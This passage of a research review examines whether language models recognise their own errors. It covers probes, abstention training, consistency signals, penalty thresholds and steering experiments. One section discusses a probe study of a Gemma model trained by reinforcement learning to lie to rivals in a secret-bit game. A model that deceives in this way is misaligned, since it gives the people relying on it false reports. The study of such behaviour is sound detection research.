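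On the paper's benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones, and 20% of those about events after its training data ended. Recognizing a recent date therefore helps predict errors. The correctness probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and trailed it by 2.5 on the obscure ones. Both differences are within the variation between test splits.

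On two public datasets, the result depended on the model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a probe added to the best text baseline, on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusals removed | 20.8 | 17.7 |

Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the larger Qwen model gained little. Refusals don't explain it either, although Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions. The paper counts refusals as wrong answers, so a probe could have predicted those by detecting that the model was about to refuse. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label when it was applied to a different dataset without refitting. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average margin turned negative.

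Testing on new data can also show that a classifier relies on the question text. Liu and colleagues found that text-only classifiers came within a few points of their detector on familiar datasets but fell far behind it on the hardest new ones.

Some tests of self-knowledge don't require any information about the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes a model's awareness of the question from its awareness of itself. Its example is the SelfAware dataset, which labels each question answerable or unanswerable regardless of which model is tested, so a probe can learn the labels from the questions alone.

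Another model's activations are a stronger baseline than the text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, from either its own activations or those of a similar-sized model that read the same question. The other model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. This is partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

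On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's activations for facts, and none for mathematics. The factual result is good evidence that the activations contain some knowledge specific to the model. But choosing these questions also handicaps the rival probe, because any sign it detects of the other model's success now pushes it toward the wrong prediction. The gap therefore shows model-specific information in at least one of the two models, not necessarily in the one whose answers the probe predicts. Ashuach and colleagues found the gap for all three models, which makes it less likely that a single unusual model explains the result.

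### Recall without truth

Popular subjects present another difficulty. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a real association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors of this kind from errors that have little to do with the subject.

They blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if its change exceeded the average for right answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

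| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model, yet they detect unassociated errors about as well as answer probability does. A single probe with the two AUROCs in the first row would score 0.89 on all errors together, because only 16% of them are associated. Among the most popular subjects, 29% of errors are associated, compared with about 1% among the least popular. A test made up mostly of obscure subjects therefore makes the probe look better than it is.

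Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the method selects errors by how strongly they depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation that played no role in the selection. The activations also reflect more than recall, since the probe's score is 0.69.

Abstention training had the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions with unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it refused associated errors no more often than right answers. At these rates, the model would withhold 73% of the errors and 30% of the right answers on LLaMA's full mix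 of questions, which looks like fairly good discrimination. When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new ones.

### Labels that coincide

If two properties always coincide in the data used to fit a probe, it is unclear which one the probe tracks, however accurate it is. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted there to detect the truth is identical to one fitted to detect the prescribed answer.

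With rivals, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time, a last-layer probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and hence 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the model had not hidden or lost the truth.

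Perfect accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which property a probe will track elsewhere. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe and a frozen probe from another prompt were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, the refitted probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080, while the frozen probe had 0.986. Frozen and refitted probes can therefore differ even without drift or lost information, because the fitting data don't determine which property a probe tracks.

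The game is much simpler than factual question answering. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The mixed fitting set was also about twice as large and included labeled rival conversations, so Jayabahu can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The correctness labels used for probes overlap heavily, but not completely, with the model's own judgments of its answers. Gulati and Wunder had pointed out this ambiguity, and Lu (2026) compared the two in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Lu sampled eight answers to each mathematics or film question and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The model then judged one right and one wrong answer per question, and Lu kept only the pairs where both judgments were confident.

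Lu used the same kind of difference-of-averages probe as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, fitted without information about the model's judgments. To separate correctness from judgment, Lu looked at right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. The tests covered four models, with the probe's direction transferred from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Its AUROC for correctness on these cases was between 0.13 and 0.43, so it followed the model's judgment more than the truth.

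Lu selected questions on which the model's answers vary, which excludes the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. The selection also doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, and a probe that fails on them can still work well overall. A predictor other than the difference between two averages might do better. Still, the result shows that fitting a probe to gold labels isn't enough to make it measure correctness.

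### Consistency as self-knowledge

Yax and colleagues make a good case that consistency is more than a shortcut. A model has no direct access to the truth, and false statements in its training data can produce beliefs as firm as true ones do, so they argue that consistency is the best estimate of correctness available from the inside. They compare it to first-person knowledge, because it depends on the model's present state and is available for any question. Accuracy tracking is more like third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could get from a record of the model's past answers. In their experiments, consistency was the signal that carried over to new subjects. They also cite a study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they perceived reflected self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

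Consistency can also be a very useful signal of correctness. Qwen3.5-9B answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly without documents. On these questions, the best method based on agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Liu and colleagues' own detector. Agreement predicted correctness much less well on other datasets, which Liu and colleagues attribute to answers that are confidently and consistently wrong.

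A model that abstains when its answers vary uses real information about itself, but researchers can already get that information by sampling the untrained model. If abstention training adds only the ability to use this information, the model has learned to act on its uncertainty in a single pass. This takes less compute than drawing ten samples, but the model's errors are no easier to detect than before.

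The claim that consistency is the best inside estimate also goes beyond the evidence. The probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* picked up a signal where consistency provided none. Consistency may also become less useful as models improve. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so a growing share of errors were ones that consistency can't flag. Training can also create more such errors, because rewarding a model for its most common answer, as He, Zuo and colleagues did, makes its answers more consistent whether or not they are right.

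### What "learned its limits" would require

Saying a model has learned its limits suggests that it can recognize questions it would get wrong, including those it would answer wrongly in the same way every time. A rise in overall AUROC doesn't establish that. The trained model must also separate right from wrong answers better than the original did, both among consistent answers and on popular subjects. The evaluation should compare each model's score with what the question text alone predicts. It should also collect forced answers from each model separately, because training can change which answers are consistent.

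If the model improves only on questions where its answers vary, it is more accurate to say that it has learned to abstain when uncertain. This can prevent many errors, but it would give little protection to a user who asks about a common misconception. If a text classifier matches the improvement, the model may have learned only which kinds of question are hard. That can also prevent many errors, but it might give little protection to a user who asks about an unfamiliar field.

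The difference also affects training labels. If GeoDe's probe tracked consistency, a question to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer would lie far from the boundary on the "known" side. GeoDe would keep the question and train the model on the reference answer, so training would never pair "I don't know" with an error of this type. R-Tuning would label the same question unknown, because its gold labels don't depend on how consistently the model answers. Asaria and colleagues encountered a closely related problem when they based their labels on the probability of the model's answer.

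## Behavioural and intervention tests of self-knowledge

A model trained on a probe's labels may only reproduce the probe's predictions, including its mistakes. To test this, researchers can compare well-chosen questions, or change one thing about the question or the model, and check whether the model abstains on the questions it gets wrong when forced to answer. The table lists the results expected from a model that recognizes its own errors and from one that follows a signal that no longer tracks accuracy.

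| Test | With self-knowledge | With a decoupled signal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare questions with equal probe scores | Abstains more where the forced answer is wrong | Abstains equally on right and wrong |
| Teach, remove or supply a fact | Abstention changes for that question only | Abstention stays the same, or changes for the whole subject |
| Raise the stated penalty for errors | Drops the least certain questions first | Stays flat, or drops questions in no consistent order |
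| Change the wording, format or language | Abstention moves only where the forced answers change | Abstention moves to other questions |
| Remove the probed direction | Abstentions get worse at picking out errors | The number of abstentions may change, but they didn't pick out errors to begin with |

### Questions with equal probe scores

In the matched-score test, researchers score each held-out question with a frozen probe. The probe should read the original model's activations, because those produced the training labels. Researchers then group questions with nearly equal scores. Within each group, they compare how often the trained model abstains when its own forced answer is right and when it is wrong.

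In this hypothetical example, two trained models, E and F, have the same forced answers to 600 questions, and each abstains on 300.

| Probe score | Forced answers: right / wrong | Model E abstains: right / wrong | Model F abstains: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.25 | 50 / 150 | 25 / 135 | 40 / 120 |
| 0.50–0.55 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 150 / 50 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 |
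| All | 300 / 300 | 75 / 225 | 120 / 180 |

Within each probe-score group, model F withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate (80%, 50% and 20%). All its discrimination therefore comes from the probe score, even though its overall rates, 60% of errors and 40% of right answers, suggest some self-knowledge. In the middle group, model E withholds 70% of its errors and 30% of its right answers. The standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so chance can't explain it, and model E must be using information that the probe lacks.

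Model F's abstentions can still be useful, but only to the extent that the probe is accurate. For example, Asaria and colleagues trained models to copy a frozen confidence signal that failed to detect confident factual errors, and the models failed to detect them too.

Groups that are too wide give a false positive. A single group from 0.20 to 0.80 would contain all 600 questions, and model F would appear to beat the probe. Drift has the same effect if the probe reads the trained model's activations, because it makes the probe's scores less accurate and therefore easier to beat. A model that copies the probe almost perfectly causes a different problem. It abstains on nearly everything below the threshold and almost nothing above it, so only the few groups near the threshold contain both answers and abstentions.

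A positive result also does not identify the extra information, which could be the question's topic or something the original model already used. Researchers should run the test on the original model too, using its probability of "I don't know", and count only the increase as a gain from training.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold. As another control, Moon trained a copy on a different model's labels. The first model's abstentions were no better than the copy's, so Moon concludes that the training taught the model which questions are difficult rather than what it knows. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better, though in a single run on 500 questions.

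The matched-score test is a proposal, but one published analysis comes close to it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option factual questions, first without and then with a fifth option to abstain. The first round forced an answer and gave two measures of confidence, the probability of the chosen option and the model's own rating of its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, they then looked in the activations for information about correctness that neither measure captured, and tested whether it predicted abstention. The AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing.

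Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention and that Gemma has no privileged access to whether it is right. However, a probe on the same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the test had little correctness signal to use. Gemma also had no special abstention training, so the result is a baseline for models with that training and doesn't show whether they have such access.

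### Changing what the model knows

If a model abstains because it lacks a fact, teaching it the fact should end the abstention. For example, if a model replies "I don't know" when asked who designed a certain bridge, and researchers then fine-tune it on the designer's name, it should start answering that question. It should still abstain when asked what year the bridge opened or who designed a similar bridge, provided it still gets those questions wrong when forced to answer.

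The hypothetical figures below show why the neighbors matter.

| | Taught questions | Neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers that are right, both models | 5% → 90% | 5% → 5% |
| Abstention, model G | 80% → 20% | 80% → 77% |
| Abstention, model H | 80% → 20% | 80% → 30% |

The models look identical on the taught questions alone. Model G's abstention rate fell by 57 points more on the taught questions than on their neighbors, while model H's fell by only 10 points more. Model H probably responds to how familiar the bridge is. The test should also include unrelated questions, because fine-tuning on answers can make a model answer all questions more often.

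This design with neighbors is a proposal, but researchers have measured self-assessment after teaching models new facts. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, self-judgment mostly got worse, with mistakes in both directions. Some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would now get right. AUROC fell less for the larger Qwen models, but they more often judged that they could answer questions they got wrong. A general habit of answering more would explain only the second kind of mistake.

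In the ESMA experiment on fictional stories, Park and colleagues controlled what their trained model knew. It answered 1.5% of the questions about the stories correctly before it learned the facts and 51.6% afterwards. This rules out familiarity with the subject from the model's original training, but not from the fine-tuning. They taught the model half of the question–answer pairs. If the test covered both halves, as the 51.6% suggests, a model could do well by saying "yes" to questions it had seen. Testing the taught facts with new wording, alongside untaught questions about the same stories, would distinguish self-knowledge from recognition of those questions.

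The order of training matters too. The ESMA experiment trained self-assessment after teaching the facts. A stricter test would train abstention first, then teach the facts with no further abstention training. If abstention then dropped only on questions the new facts answer, the model would be responding to its new knowledge without new abstention labels.

#### Removing a fact

Removing a fact should have the opposite effect, but it is hard to confirm that a fact is gone. Methods for this are called machine unlearning. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes that after unlearning, a model should be as uncertain about the fact as a model that never saw it:

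H(Y | X, R) after unlearning ≈ H(Y | X, R) for a model trained without the fact

Here X is the subject, R the relation, Y the possible answers and H the entropy. For example, if a model trained without a person's place of birth would spread its probability evenly over eight towns, its entropy would be 3 bits. A model that names one wrong town with 99% probability has an entropy close to 0, so it has replaced the fact with a false one instead of becoming ignorant.

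*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* also treats refusal as a sign that unlearning worked. This would be circular in a test of self-knowledge, which has to establish whether refusal follows lost knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), on models that read images as well as text, warns that refusal can hide intact knowledge. It therefore checks its own method with forced-choice and adversarial questions, and finds no sign that the removed facts survive.

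Training a model to refuse questions about removed facts can't test its self-knowledge, because the refusals show that the training worked, not that the model noticed a gap in what it knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" about removed facts, it often fails to refuse when the questions are reworded. A test of self-knowledge needs to remove the facts without any refusal training, then force the model to answer questions about them to confirm that they are gone.

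#### Putting the answer in the prompt

Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one naming the bridge's architect, is much easier than changing the model's weights, and researchers can repeat it for thousands of questions. The model should then answer the question about the architect but still abstain on the opening date. Researchers can compare this with two other prompts, one that adds an unrelated sentence of the same length and one that adds a sentence about the bridge without naming the architect. If the sentence about the bridge also makes the model answer the architect question, the model is reacting to the subject or the extra text.

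A model can pass this test without any knowledge of its own memory. For instance, a model trained with Trust-Align bases its answers on the supplied documents, so it would respond perfectly to the added sentence but also abstain on questions it could reliably answer from memory. The test therefore needs some questions that the model can answer without documents.

### Varying the penalty for errors

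If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Penalties of 0.25, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 20%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If a model's chances of being right on four questions are 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%, it should answer all four at the lowest penalty, then three, two and one as the penalty rises. It should drop the hardest question first, and once it declines a question, it should also decline it at every higher penalty.

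Many models barely react to the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised this penalty from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. Across several recent models, both the abstention rate and the stated confidence stayed nearly flat. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

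Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, which the researchers take as evidence that the models' stated confidence was useful but they weren't acting on it. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining, so much of the gain could come from answering less.

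How a prompt describes the payoffs can matter more than their size. In one experiment in *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer only when its confidence is above (λ + r)/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer and r is the reward for abstaining. That threshold is 70% here. Raising the penalty to 100 lifts it to 99.4%, and raising the reward to 40 instead makes abstaining the best choice every time. Either change should make the model abstain almost always, but it was far more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty.

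Kumaran and colleagues got a stronger response when they told models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right and to abstain if that likelihood was below a stated percentage. Models abstained more often as the percentage rose, and both the threshold and the confidence measured earlier helped predict abstention. The models still applied the rule loosely. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a calibrated model would have answered them all.

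Moon checked the order of the decisions as well as their number. Without the line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although abstention should have risen. Depending on the model, 1% to 40% of questions had at least one reversal, where the model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

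A model can fail this test because it doesn't apply the rule, even if it has a good sense of what it knows. To check for this, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 main models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, they abstained only about 3 points more often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

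A flat response can be reasonable. With the "I abstain" line, OLMo 3 abstained on nearly every question at every threshold, which is what it should do if its estimated chance of being right is below 50% on almost all of them. In that case the model is badly calibrated, since an external threshold on its recalibrated confidence would have let it answer many more questions.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty for wrong answers appeared only in the prompt. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty did produce suitably cautious or bold models, and these beat a single model trained to adjust to whichever penalty the prompt stated. A model that abstains well at its training penalty may therefore have learned only one threshold, so the test should include penalties it hasn't seen.

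Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3, trained at thresholds of 50% and 90%, answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. A second version, trained at four thresholds, was much more consistent. It answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and reversed its decision on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version.

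### Changing the wording, format and language

Both versions almost stopped abstaining when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, though this request has no bearing on what the model knows. At a threshold of 75%, the first version's coverage rose from 1% to at least 93%, and the second version's also rose to 93%. The second version had put its abstentions in nearly perfect order across thresholds, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that abstention will survive a small change to the prompt.

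The 12 main models were also sensitive to wording before any such training. With the threshold fixed at 75%, they abstained on 10% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. They abstained on 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and on 55% when it simply allowed them to abstain and gave no threshold.

Results from a single prompt can understate or overstate how well a model follows an abstention threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, where 13 of the 20 produced rates above 80%. The result from the selected prompt shows that Gemma can follow a threshold under some wordings, but it overstates how reliably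 Gemma does so.

A change in the abstention rate alone doesn't count against self-knowledge, because wording can shift the model's threshold for abstaining. Researchers can instead rank the questions by the probability of "I don't know" under each wording and check whether the same questions stay at the top. They also need to have the model answer the questions again under each wording, without the option to abstain, since rewording may help it recall a fact.

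A more demanding version of the test removes cues from the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that type named a year. It never refused an obscure question about earlier events, although it got most of those wrong. Recent dates therefore seem to trigger its refusals. A follow-up experiment could remove the year from the recent questions, add recent dates to questions the model can answer, and check whether the refusals depend on the dates.

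Park and colleagues tested ESMA across prompt formats by measuring how often three things agreed: whether the model's answer was right, whether it said "yes" or "no" when asked if it knew the answer, and whether it answered or said "I don't know" in a separate prompt. ESMA raised this agreement from 31% to 46% in the 1.5B model, from 29% to 60% in the 3B model and from 35% to 55% in the 7B model. Park and colleagues take the gains as evidence of a consistent internal signal.

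For the smallest model, the figures don't support that conclusion well. After training, its "yes" or "no" was correct for 69% of questions and its choice to abstain or answer for 65%. If the two formats made mistakes independently, both would be correct for 0.69 × 0.65, or about 45%, which is almost the observed 46%. A shared signal should make them fail on the same questions and push the figure higher. The larger models show more of this overlap, with 60% against an expected 54% for the 3B model and 55% against 47% for the 7B model. (The comparison is approximate, because the model's answers can differ between prompts.)

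Asking the same question in two languages can show whether a model's abstention depends on what it knows or only on the topic. A model may recall a fact in English but not in Korean, and its abstention should then differ between the two versions. The best questions are those it gets right in one language and wrong in the other, because its knowledge changes while the subject stays the same. The set should include some questions it gets right only in English and some it gets right only in Korean. Otherwise, a model that abstains more often in Korean, whatever the question, would appear to know its limits. This test is also a proposal, as the ESMA results in other languages don't pair questions in this way.

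### Adding and removing a direction

Interventions on activations test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along it. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the activation h with h − (h·v)v. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), h·v is 7 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v.

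Random directions serve as a control, as in Countdown, because any large enough change can disrupt a model. For ablation, a random direction is often too weak a control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and removing a random one usually removes very little. A direction with variance similar to that of the probe direction, or one from a probe for an unrelated property, is a fairer control.

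Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with a direction for confidence. They chose 50 questions that the model answered correctly: 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 where it had only a slight preference for its answer. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on the two sets. They then added this vector or its opposite at middle layers on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 7% at one extreme of steering and 66.5% at the other.

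This is strong evidence that the model's abstentions depend on something along this direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction tracks correctness. At the cautious extreme, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the bold extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If steering didn't change the answers themselves, the model was right on about 51% of the questions it answered only at the bold extreme. Steering toward caution therefore made the model skip questions that were only slightly harder than those it still answered, much as moving the threshold on a weak signal would.

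One reason for this is that the vector partly represents the choice to answer. Kumaran and colleagues built it using a measure of confidence equal to the probability of the best answer minus that of abstaining. They also report that 67% of the steering effect passed through a shift in probability from abstaining to answering. But the model always picks the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain.

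A direction can fully control abstention without tracking accuracy. Model B in the first section abstained on 400 of 1,000 questions, and its abstentions predicted its errors no better than chance. Suppose those 400 were exactly the questions with rare names, and one direction in the model's activations represented rarity. Ablating that direction would cut abstentions from 400 to 0, while ablating random directions would have no effect. This would show that the direction controls abstention, even though the original abstentions had an AUROC of 0.5.

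Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o. The probability of its chosen option had an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness and predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording features did. Yet the abstentions were a poor guide to which answers would have been wrong. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on the remaining 56.6%. Assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of the abstentions withheld a right answer, and type-2 d′ was only about 0.26. The prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct option, which could explain the high abstention rate but not the low d′.

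Tests of self-knowledge should measure how an intervention changes discrimination as well as the abstention rate. Researchers can compute the AUROC of the model's probability of "I don't know" against the correctness of fresh forced answers, with the direction intact and with it ablated. A fall in AUROC that ablating control directions doesn't produce would show that the model uses the direction to tell its right answers from its errors. Researchers should also check the forced answers under ablation, because an intervention that makes the model forget facts would change which abstentions are justified.

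Steering may also affect only the first few words of a reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along any of three candidate directions made most wrong answers begin like refusals, typically with "As". Only about a third of these became real refusals. Writing the same opening into the reply, without changing the activations, produced the same share of real refusals. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so a successful push along one doesn't show that it is the direction the model uses. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact, which suggests that the directions control how a reply opens rather than the knowledge behind it.

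Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gives the opposite example, in which a probe closely tracks a model's answers but removing the probe's direction hardly changes them. When asked to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Linear truth probes, which predict whether a statement is true, also shifted toward "true" on these falsehoods. On its own, this shift might suggest that the persona changes what the model represents as true, and that the answers follow from that.

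Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would leave it at about 57%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and with LoRA fine-tuning, and concluded that some other feature at the answer's position accounts for most of the effect.

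Even the 13% may not be specific to truth, because removing comparable control directions might have a similar effect. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model could still be using information about truth when it answers, despite the small effect, because it may hold the same information in several directions or later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed. The persona also changes what the model is supposed to say, which makes this a different problem from recognizing its own errors. A related LessWrong post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, separates the persona's influence from that of truth by comparing statements that people of the persona's era believed with others on the same topics that they didn't. Both kinds are false today, so any difference between them comes from the persona.
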